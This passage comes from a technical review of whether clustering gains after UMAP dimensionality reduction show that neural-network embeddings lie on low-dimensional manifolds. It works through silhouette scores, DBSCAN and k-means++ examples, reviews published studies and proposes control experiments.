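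They illustrate the problem with six objects in two groups of three. The distances within the first group are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and those within the second are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.75. The distance between objects 2 and 4, which belong to different groups, is also 0.75, and all other distances between the groups are greater than 1. DBSCAN, set here to require two neighbours, cannot recover both groups at any radius. A radius of 0.75 or more merges everything into one cluster through the link between 2 and 4. With any smaller radius, the second group is not found, because none of its members has two neighbours.

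UMAP's graph solves this before the layout step. Object 6's nearest neighbours are 0.75 away, so both of its links within the second group get full weight. The link from 2 to 4 is just as long, but it is not the shortest link of either object, and with UMAP's neighbour setting at 3 it gets a weight of 0.58. Herrmann and colleagues turned each weight *v* into a distance 1 − *v* and ran DBSCAN on these distances, which found the two groups at every radius from 0.01 to 0.42. Running UMAP's layout as well widened the range to 0.70–6.76 on average.

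Larger simulations gave the same result. Each dataset had 1,500 points in three Gaussian clusters, and Herrmann and colleagues tried DBSCAN with 5,000 radii. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of points belongs together. It is corrected for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In 100 dimensions, DBSCAN's best score without UMAP was 0.003.

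The cause is the same as for the two round clusters in 768 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, typical distances were 14.1 within a cluster and 15.0 between neighbouring clusters, a gap no larger than the random variation. The cluster means differed by 0.5 in every coordinate, so adding coordinates moved the centres farther apart. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical distances were 44.7 and 47.4, and the gap was nearly three times the variation. DBSCAN therefore did better in 1,000 dimensions than in 100.

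Herrmann and colleagues conclude that clustering performance depends on how well the clusters are separated in the space where the algorithm works, not on the number of dimensions. Lowe and colleagues, by contrast, tried reduction because of the "curse of dimensionality."

DBSCAN clustered all four simulated datasets better after UMAP reduced the points to a plane, using 5 neighbours and otherwise default settings, and it clustered three of them perfectly. Without UMAP, DBSCAN's best radius ranged from 0.9 to 42.64 across the datasets, whereas with UMAP the suitable radii began near zero for all four. Herrmann and colleagues report similar improvements on real images, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

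They also report what UMAP loses. In one test, 30,000 points lay on three nested spheres. UMAP's flat layout kept the spheres apart and exaggerated the gaps, but it did not show that they were nested, and the positions of the three groups varied between layouts. With 15 neighbours each sphere became roughly a circle, and with 7 the outline was less regular. They interpret this as UMAP preserving which points belong together while losing much of the geometry. Lowe and colleagues explain UMAP's success differently.

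### Other reductions on other data

Results from outside neural networks are more mixed. Amate and colleagues review several comparisons that included UMAP. In one, by Allaoui and colleagues, UMAP improved every clustering algorithm on every dataset, raising accuracy by up to 60 per cent. In simulations by Dalmaijer and colleagues, k-means and agglomerative clustering performed about equally well with and without reduction, and only HDBSCAN improved markedly. Lötsch and colleagues tested six reductions on biomedical data and found that PCA often matched or beat UMAP and t-SNE.

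Amate and colleagues' own study left out UMAP and t-SNE because their results can be hard to reproduce. They tested five other reductions:

- PCA
- kernel PCA, which applies PCA to similarities that fade with distance
- Isomap, which measures distances along a neighbour graph
- multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce the original distances in fewer dimensions
- a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses the data and rebuilds it.

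They combined these with k-means, agglomerative clustering, Gaussian mixtures (which fit a set of bell-shaped clouds to the data) and OPTICS, another density-based method. The data were 1,165 artificial datasets and 20 real ones with 3 to 166 features, far fewer than the 768 or more of a typical embedding. The table gives the average change in ARI, in hundredths, on the real datasets after reduction to one dimension fewer than the number of clusters, but never below two dimensions.

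| Algorithm | PCA | Kernel PCA | Isomap | Datasets where kernel PCA helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.1 | 60% |
| Agglomerative | +3.1 | +11.4 | +2.7 | 80% |
| Gaussian mixture | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.7 | 40% |
| OPTICS | +10.7 | +15.3 | +12.1 | 75% |

None of the gains for k-means was statistically significant. With Gaussian mixtures, every reduction lowered the average score on the real datasets, whatever the number of dimensions. Amate and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on matching the reduction to the algorithm and the data, and that researchers should not assume reducing first is always better.

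On the artificial datasets, the outcome depended strongly on the shape of the clusters. On crescent-shaped clusters that Amate and colleagues placed in 10 to 200 dimensions, Isomap raised the average ARI of k-means from 0.54 to 0.74. On elongated clusters that were far apart, it lowered the average from 0.91 to 0.43. Isomap needs a connected neighbour graph, so the program kept doubling the number of neighbours until it had one. The extra links may have bridged the gaps that made those clusters easy to find.

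## What a better clustering score shows about geometry

Written out in full, the step from clustering to geometry is a short argument:

1. Clusters match the labels better after UMAP than after PCA or no reduction.
2. UMAP can follow a curved, low-dimensional manifold, and PCA cannot.
3. So the embeddings lie on a curved, low-dimensional manifold.

Lowe and colleagues found the first statement true of most trained image networks, and the second roughly describes how the two methods differ. The conclusion also requires that UMAP would be unlikely to score higher without such a manifold. If UMAP scores higher nine times in ten when the manifold exists and one time in ten when it doesn't, then seeing it score higher should move a reader from even odds to 90 per cent confidence that the manifold exists. If it scores higher eight times in ten without the manifold, the same reader should move only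 to 53 per cent.

### What clustering can show

If clusters built from UMAP's graph match the labels, near neighbours must tend to share labels, because the graph contains little besides lists of neighbours. A program could then label a new picture fairly well by copying the label of the most similar labelled picture.

Clustering can also show that one encoder groups a dataset better than another. In tests by Lowe and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with labels had an average AMI of 70 on ImageNet photographs, compared with 44 for one trained with DINO. The DINO network did better on flowers (78 to 62) and tumour slides (43 to 26). Fine-tuning the networks trained without labels, except MAE, on the ImageNet categories raised their scores by an average of 11.1 points on data similar to ImageNet and lowered them by 5.8 on very different data. These comparisons are valid whatever the shape of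 the embedding space, because they concern only which pictures each network places together.

A third use is to compare the clusters in real embeddings with those that the same method finds in random data of the same spread. If the real clusters are much more distinct, they are not just an artifact of the method. None of these uses requires or produces an estimate of dimension.

### Groups without a low dimension

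The missing premise fails in a case that can be worked out by hand. Suppose there are 100 round Gaussian clusters of 100 points each in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and every two centres 27.7 apart. (For example, each centre could lie 19.6 along its own axis.) A point can move away from its centre in all 768 directions, so the local dimension is 768. PCA needs 711 directions to reach 95 per cent of the variance, so the linear claim fails too. Yet assigning every point to the nearest centre would make no mistakes, because the midpoint between two centres is almost 14 standard deviations from each.

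Two points are typically √(2 × 768) = 39.2 apart if they are in the same cluster and √(2 × 768 + 27.7²) = 48.0 apart if they are in different clusters. The silhouette score is therefore about (48.0 − 39.2)/48.0, or 0.18. It would be slightly lower in a real sample, because the score uses the nearest of the other 99 clusters. A point's nearest neighbours are still almost all from its own cluster, even though a score of 0.18 would normally be read as a sign of very weak clustering. Its 99 cluster-mates are mostly between 37 and 41 away, and the nearest of the 9,900 other points is about 44 away.

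The score is low because of the number of dimensions. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, point out that for any point, the ratio of the two averages in the silhouette formula cannot exceed the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest. If the number of points is fixed and adding dimensions pushes the largest-to-smallest ratio towards 1, the silhouette score goes to 0 however the points are clustered.

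UMAP would raise the silhouette score far above 0.18, although the data contain no low-dimensional surface. With 30 neighbours per point, the setting that Lowe and colleagues used, almost every link joins two points in the same cluster, so the graph splits into 100 separate pieces. In the layout, links pull each cluster together, and random repulsion pushes the clusters apart because nothing pulls them towards each other. UMAP would therefore produce 100 tight clumps with wide gaps between them.

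Scores based on labels could also rise after UMAP, even though the clusters were perfectly separable from the start. Basic k-means++ picks its starting centres one at a time, choosing each point with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already picked. Before UMAP, this squared distance is about 1,536 for points in a cluster that already has a centre and 2,304 for points in a cluster without one. A cluster without a centre is thus only 1.5 times as likely to get the next one as a cluster that has one, so 100 picks would reach only about 69 of the 100 clusters. k-means would then tend to merge some true clusters and split others. After UMAP, the squared distances would differ by a much larger factor, so nearly every pick would land in a new cluster. Programs that compare several candidates before each pick miss fewer clusters, so they would gain less from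 UMAP.

PCA would also help here. If it kept exactly the 99 directions in which the centres differ, the typical distances within and between clusters would become 14.1 and 31.1, and the silhouette score would rise to about 0.55. UMAP would still score higher, because it also shrinks each cluster, while PCA doesn't change the scatter in the directions it keeps. Nothing in this dataset is curved, so a higher score for UMAP than for PCA is not evidence of curvature.

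These figures are calculated, but Herrmann and colleagues published a simulation of the same kind. DBSCAN did poorly on their 100-dimensional data until they applied UMAP. Their clusters were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so each cluster was itself 100-dimensional.

### A low dimension without groups

The opposite case is easier to construct. Spread points evenly along a line segment of length 1 and cut it in half. The segment has intrinsic dimension 1 and no groups. For a point at distance *x* from the outer end of its half, the average distance to its own half is 2*x*² − *x* + 0.25, and the average distance to the other half is 0.75 − *x*. Its silhouette score is therefore

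*s*(*x*) = (0.5 − 2*x*²) / (0.75 − *x*).

A point's silhouette score is 0.67 at the outer end of its half, 0.75 in the middle of the half and 0 at the cut, and the average is 0.63. An arbitrary cut through a continuous line therefore scores higher than 100 perfectly distinct groups, which score 0.18.

Poor agreement with labels doesn't indicate a high dimension either. Lowe and colleagues clustered photographs of faces labelled by age, and the average AMI was between 6 and 11 for every trained network. The networks may not have represented age. But a network that arranged the faces along a smooth curve from infancy to old age, with wide scatter around it, would also score badly, because the curve has no gaps where an algorithm could separate one year from the next. Steering experiments have produced evidence of such a curve for ages in a language model.

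### The published results reconsidered

UMAP's scores hardly changed between 5 and 200 output dimensions. This shows that the groups can be kept apart in few dimensions, but not how many dimensions the groups themselves have. In the example of 100 clusters, UMAP could arrange the disconnected pieces as separate clumps in 5, 50 or 200 dimensions with about the same score, even though the true dimension is 768.

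The choice of pipeline also depended on labels. Keeping the reduction with the highest AMI favors methods that separate the ImageNet categories. A reduction that preserved the shape of the space but left similar categories touching would score lower than one that distorted the space to separate them. In eight of the 14 networks, training had already pushed these same categories apart, because those networks had learned to predict them.

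A silhouette score measured after UMAP describes UMAP's output, and it can differ greatly from the score in the original space. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras, 2026) applied UMAP and HDBSCAN to records of 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept accounts. Each record had 27 features, such as the number of cords and the direction of their twist. These are not neural embeddings, but the method is the usual one. The paper found three clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.817 in the UMAP plane and 0.062 in the original 27 dimensions.

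The khipu clusters also reflected how people had catalogued the cords. In one cluster the records gave no twist direction, in another most cords were marked "unspecified", and in the largest 90 per cent of cords had the same twist. A two-level decision tree using only measures of how complete each record was put 91.4 per cent of the khipus in the right cluster, compared with 71.6 per cent for always guessing the largest cluster.

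Wang and Ye prove more generally that even if a score ranks clusterings correctly within each of two spaces, the better clustering may score lower when each is scored in its own space. This can happen because one space gives higher scores to every clustering, and more data do not remove the risk. They propose scoring all the clusterings in the same spaces, which they select by checking that the spaces rank the clusterings similarly. Lowe and colleagues found that the silhouette follows AMI more closely in UMAP space, so scoring clusterings there may help in ranking them. But a rise in the score from the original space to UMAP space is not evidence about the original embeddings.

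### Pixels and untrained networks

By contrast, UMAP mostly lost to PCA on raw pixels and on embeddings from networks with random weights, which Lowe and colleagues took to mean that these data are not on a low-dimensional manifold. Earlier measurements suggest otherwise for pixels. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to several image collections with 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST's handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images had 150,528 pixel values each.

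They also shrank some of the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, the size at which Lowe and colleagues clustered raw images in their search, and estimated 15 to 22 dimensions for pairs of ImageNet categories. Nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions, so all these figures may be much too low. But the same family of estimators gave 13 to 24 dimensions for the outputs of trained image classifiers. Pixels and embeddings therefore have similar estimated dimensions, while the average AMI on ImageNet is 2 for pixels and 70 for embeddings from the label-trained ResNet-50.

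Pixels probably cluster badly for the simpler reason that images with similar pixels tend to share a layout rather than a label. Two photographs of the same dog against different backgrounds differ in most of their pixels, so a picture's nearest neighbour is likely to be one with similar colours in similar places.

Lowe and colleagues describe a transition during training from Gaussian-distributed embeddings to ones "lying on a low-dimensional manifold". Schulte and Rügamer's theorem makes this hard to accept, because it applies to any network whose layers are Lipschitz, trained or not. If photographs have intrinsic dimension 40, the embeddings from a random ResNet-50 have dimension at most 40, so they cannot fill 2,048 dimensions as a Gaussian cloud would. Training could not have given the embeddings a low dimension, because they already had one. If photographs do not have a low dimension,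 the theorem sets no useful limit, and the embeddings might gain a low dimension in training, but a better clustering score would not show it.

Lowe and colleagues could reply that they meant the dimension at the distances between neighbouring images, which training can change. That is a reasonable claim, but testing it would require measuring dimension at those distances before and after training. The clustering scores measure only how well the groups match the labels.

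MAE, the exception among the trained networks, supports the same conclusion. MAE and DINO encoders of the same design process the same pictures, but UMAP helped clustering with DINO and did badly on MAE's summary token. A simpler explanation than a manifold is that UMAP sharpens whatever neighbours have in common, and that MAE's neighbours are less likely to share a category. If UMAP's success revealed a manifold, MAE would have to lack one until fine-tuning supplied it. The average AMI on ImageNet is 64 for DINO, 21 to 23 for MAE and 78 for MAE after fine-tuning, which fits the simpler explanation. However, Lowe and colleagues computed these scores after choosing the best reduction for each network, so counting how often nearest neighbours share a label would be a cleaner test.

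If clustering fails after reduction, that doesn't prove that structure is missing, either. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents real datasets whose neighbourhoods divide well into clusters that t-SNE's picture hides. Adjusting the settings or improving the optimisation did not help, because a better value of t-SNE's objective can come with a worse picture of the clusters. UMAP works in much the same way, and a similar failure there could make embeddings look shapeless.

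### The case for the manifold reading

Herrmann and colleagues defend the link between clustering and manifolds most coherently. Following Partha Niyogi and colleagues, who described clustering in 2011 as "a kind of topological question", they define clusters as the connected components of the data, the separate pieces that no continuous path joins. UMAP builds a graph to estimate which points belong to the same piece, and its layout moves the pieces apart. On this view, Lowe and colleagues did learn that the manifold has many pieces, which often correspond to categories. This also explains why the number of output dimensions hardly mattered, and why spectral clustering, which uses a similar graph, did well without UMAP.

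But a connected piece can have any dimension, whether it is a circle or a solid ball in 768 dimensions. The topological reading therefore supports the grouping claim and the part of the union-of-manifolds hypothesis about gaps, but not the part about low dimension. Herrmann and colleagues do not claim more than this, and their own Gaussian clusters have the full dimension of the space.

Another defence starts from the neighbour lists. For the two round clusters with centres 5 apart, about a quarter of the nearest neighbours were wrong in 768 dimensions, but almost none would be wrong in ten. For a given separation, good neighbour lists are more likely if the scatter within each group occupies only a few directions. UMAP's success on real embeddings is therefore some evidence that their scatter does occupy only a few directions.

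How strongly a better clustering score supports a low dimension depends on how far apart the classes are. If the two centres were 10 apart instead of 5, only about 2 per cent of the neighbours would be wrong in 768 dimensions, and a low dimension would no longer be needed to explain the success. Researchers could find out which case applies by measuring the distance between class centres in units of the scatter around them. Even a favourable result would support only the claim that the clusters vary in a few directions. The clusters could still be flat or curved, since flat clusters of low dimension have equally good neighbours.

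### Controls

Each rival explanation predicts something that researchers could check with a modest addition to the usual pipeline.

| Rival explanation | Control | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour lists produce the whole gain | Cluster UMAP's graph without the layout | Equal scores favour the rival |
| The pipeline finds groups in any cloud with this spread | Run random data with the same covariance through it | Real embeddings must score clearly higher |
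| The groups are real but neither thin nor curved | Replace each class with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance | An equal gain from UMAP favours the rival |
| UMAP wins whatever the dimension | Simulate data of known dimension | The advantage must shrink as the dimension rises |
| UMAP keeps the groups and loses the surface | Count the neighbours that survive within each class | More must survive than in a high-dimensional control |
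| Any sample of this size yields a low estimate | Calibrate the estimator on data of known dimension | The embeddings must fall well below a matched random cloud |

As a control, Herrmann and colleagues clustered six objects using the graph without the layout, and DBSCAN found both groups from the link weights alone. For larger datasets with labels, *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* proposes two measures of the graph. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with its own label. If a cat has links of weight 1 and 0.8 to other cats and 0.2 to a dog, its precision is 1.8/2, or 0.9. Recall measures how much of its class a point is linked to. Precision tends to be higher when each point has few neighbours, so the two should be read together. If precision is low, no layout based on the graph can recover the classes. If it is high but the classes are missing from the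 picture, the layout lost them. Applying these measures to MAE and DINO would show whether their neighbour lists really differ.

Contreras compared clusters of khipus with clusters in two kinds of random data, running 1,000 simulations of each. One kind was a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the khipu features. The other shuffled each feature separately among the khipus, which keeps the values of every feature but destroys the relationships between features. The real clusters scored significantly better than the Gaussian clouds, with *p* = 0.036 in the original space and at most 0.001 in the UMAP plane, but not significantly better than the shuffled data, with *p* = 0.949 and 0.159. In the original space, the shuffled data had an average silhouette score of 0.259, compared with 0.062 for the real data. Many features contained large numbers of zeros, which the Gaussian clouds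 did not reproduce, and those zeros were enough to produce clusters.

Embeddings may cluster better than either kind of random data for reasons unrelated to groups. A matched Gaussian cloud may be too easy to beat if some coordinates are very lopsided. Shuffling each coordinate separately removes the correlations between coordinates and so spreads the variance over more directions, which makes the shuffled data harder to cluster than the embeddings. Researchers should therefore compare the embeddings with both.

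They should also repeat the UMAP step. In a companion paper on another khipu database, *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus: A KFG Re-Analysis* (2026), the same code and data gave a silhouette score of 0.474 on one computer and 0.527 on another, probably because UMAP's parallel optimisation doesn't run identically on different machines. Compared with Gaussian data, the first score had *p* = 0.06 and the second *p* = 0.00. The second *p*-value came from only 30 simulations, which can't support a value below 1/31, or about 0.03.

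The most direct test of the inference is a control that fits a Gaussian to each class, because this keeps the groups and their straight-line spread but removes any curvature. It needs more images per class than there are coordinates. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, enough for the 768 coordinates of a ViT-B but not for the 2,048 of a ResNet-50. With the 50 images per class that Lowe and colleagues used in their search, each fitted Gaussian could vary in at most 49 directions, so the control would be low-dimensional by construction and couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

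**Data of known dimension.** Pope and colleagues made realistic pictures with BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and set all but ten of the numbers to zero. The pictures then have an intrinsic dimension of at most 10 because the generator, like a Lipschitz layer, cannot raise the dimension of its input. The maximum-likelihood estimates for pictures of one dog breed were close to 10. A clustering study could generate several categories with 10, 30 and 100 free numbers, embed the pictures and compare the results with and without UMAP. Freeing more numbers would probably also change how distinct the categories are, so the study would have to hold their separation steady. UMAP's advantage was large on the 100-dimensional Gaussian clusters of Herrmann and colleagues, which suggests that it would not shrink as the dimension rises.

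*A novel metric reveals previously unrecognized distortion in dimensionality reduction* (Cooley, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) compares each point's nearest neighbours before and after reduction. The score is the number of points that appear in only one of the two lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With 30 neighbours, a score of 0.95 means that only about three of a point's original neighbours remain.

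One test of the measure used points spread over spheres of known dimension, placed in a higher-dimensional space. No non-linear method in common use for single-cell data could reproduce spheres above about ten dimensions, even with the correct number of output dimensions. In the usual analyses of gene activity in single cells, which also reduce the data before clustering, 90 to 99 per cent of local neighbourhoods changed. A pipeline can lose most neighbour relationships and still produce recognisable groups. For image embeddings, if 50-dimensional UMAP keeps many more neighbours within real classes than within their Gaussian copies, the real classes have a structure that fits in few dimensions.

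A dimension estimate should come from the embeddings before UMAP, since UMAP's output cannot have more dimensions than the user requested. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) estimate dimension this way in *Manifold Bandits*, a method for choosing the problems on which to train a language model. They average the activations for each problem at a middle layer, reduce these averages with PCA and then UMAP, and cluster them with HDBSCAN. They repeat the procedure inside each cluster, stopping when the cluster's PCA-reduced activations have a low TwoNN dimension and a connected neighbour graph. They call the whole structure a "latent task manifold", but they do not assume that it is a single smooth manifold.

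This method's evidence for low dimension comes from TwoNN, and it weakens as the clusters get smaller. In high dimensions, TwoNN gives lower estimates when there are fewer points, so a small cluster may pass the test because of its size. Comparing each cluster with a matched Gaussian cloud that has the same number of points would separate the effect of size from that of low dimension.
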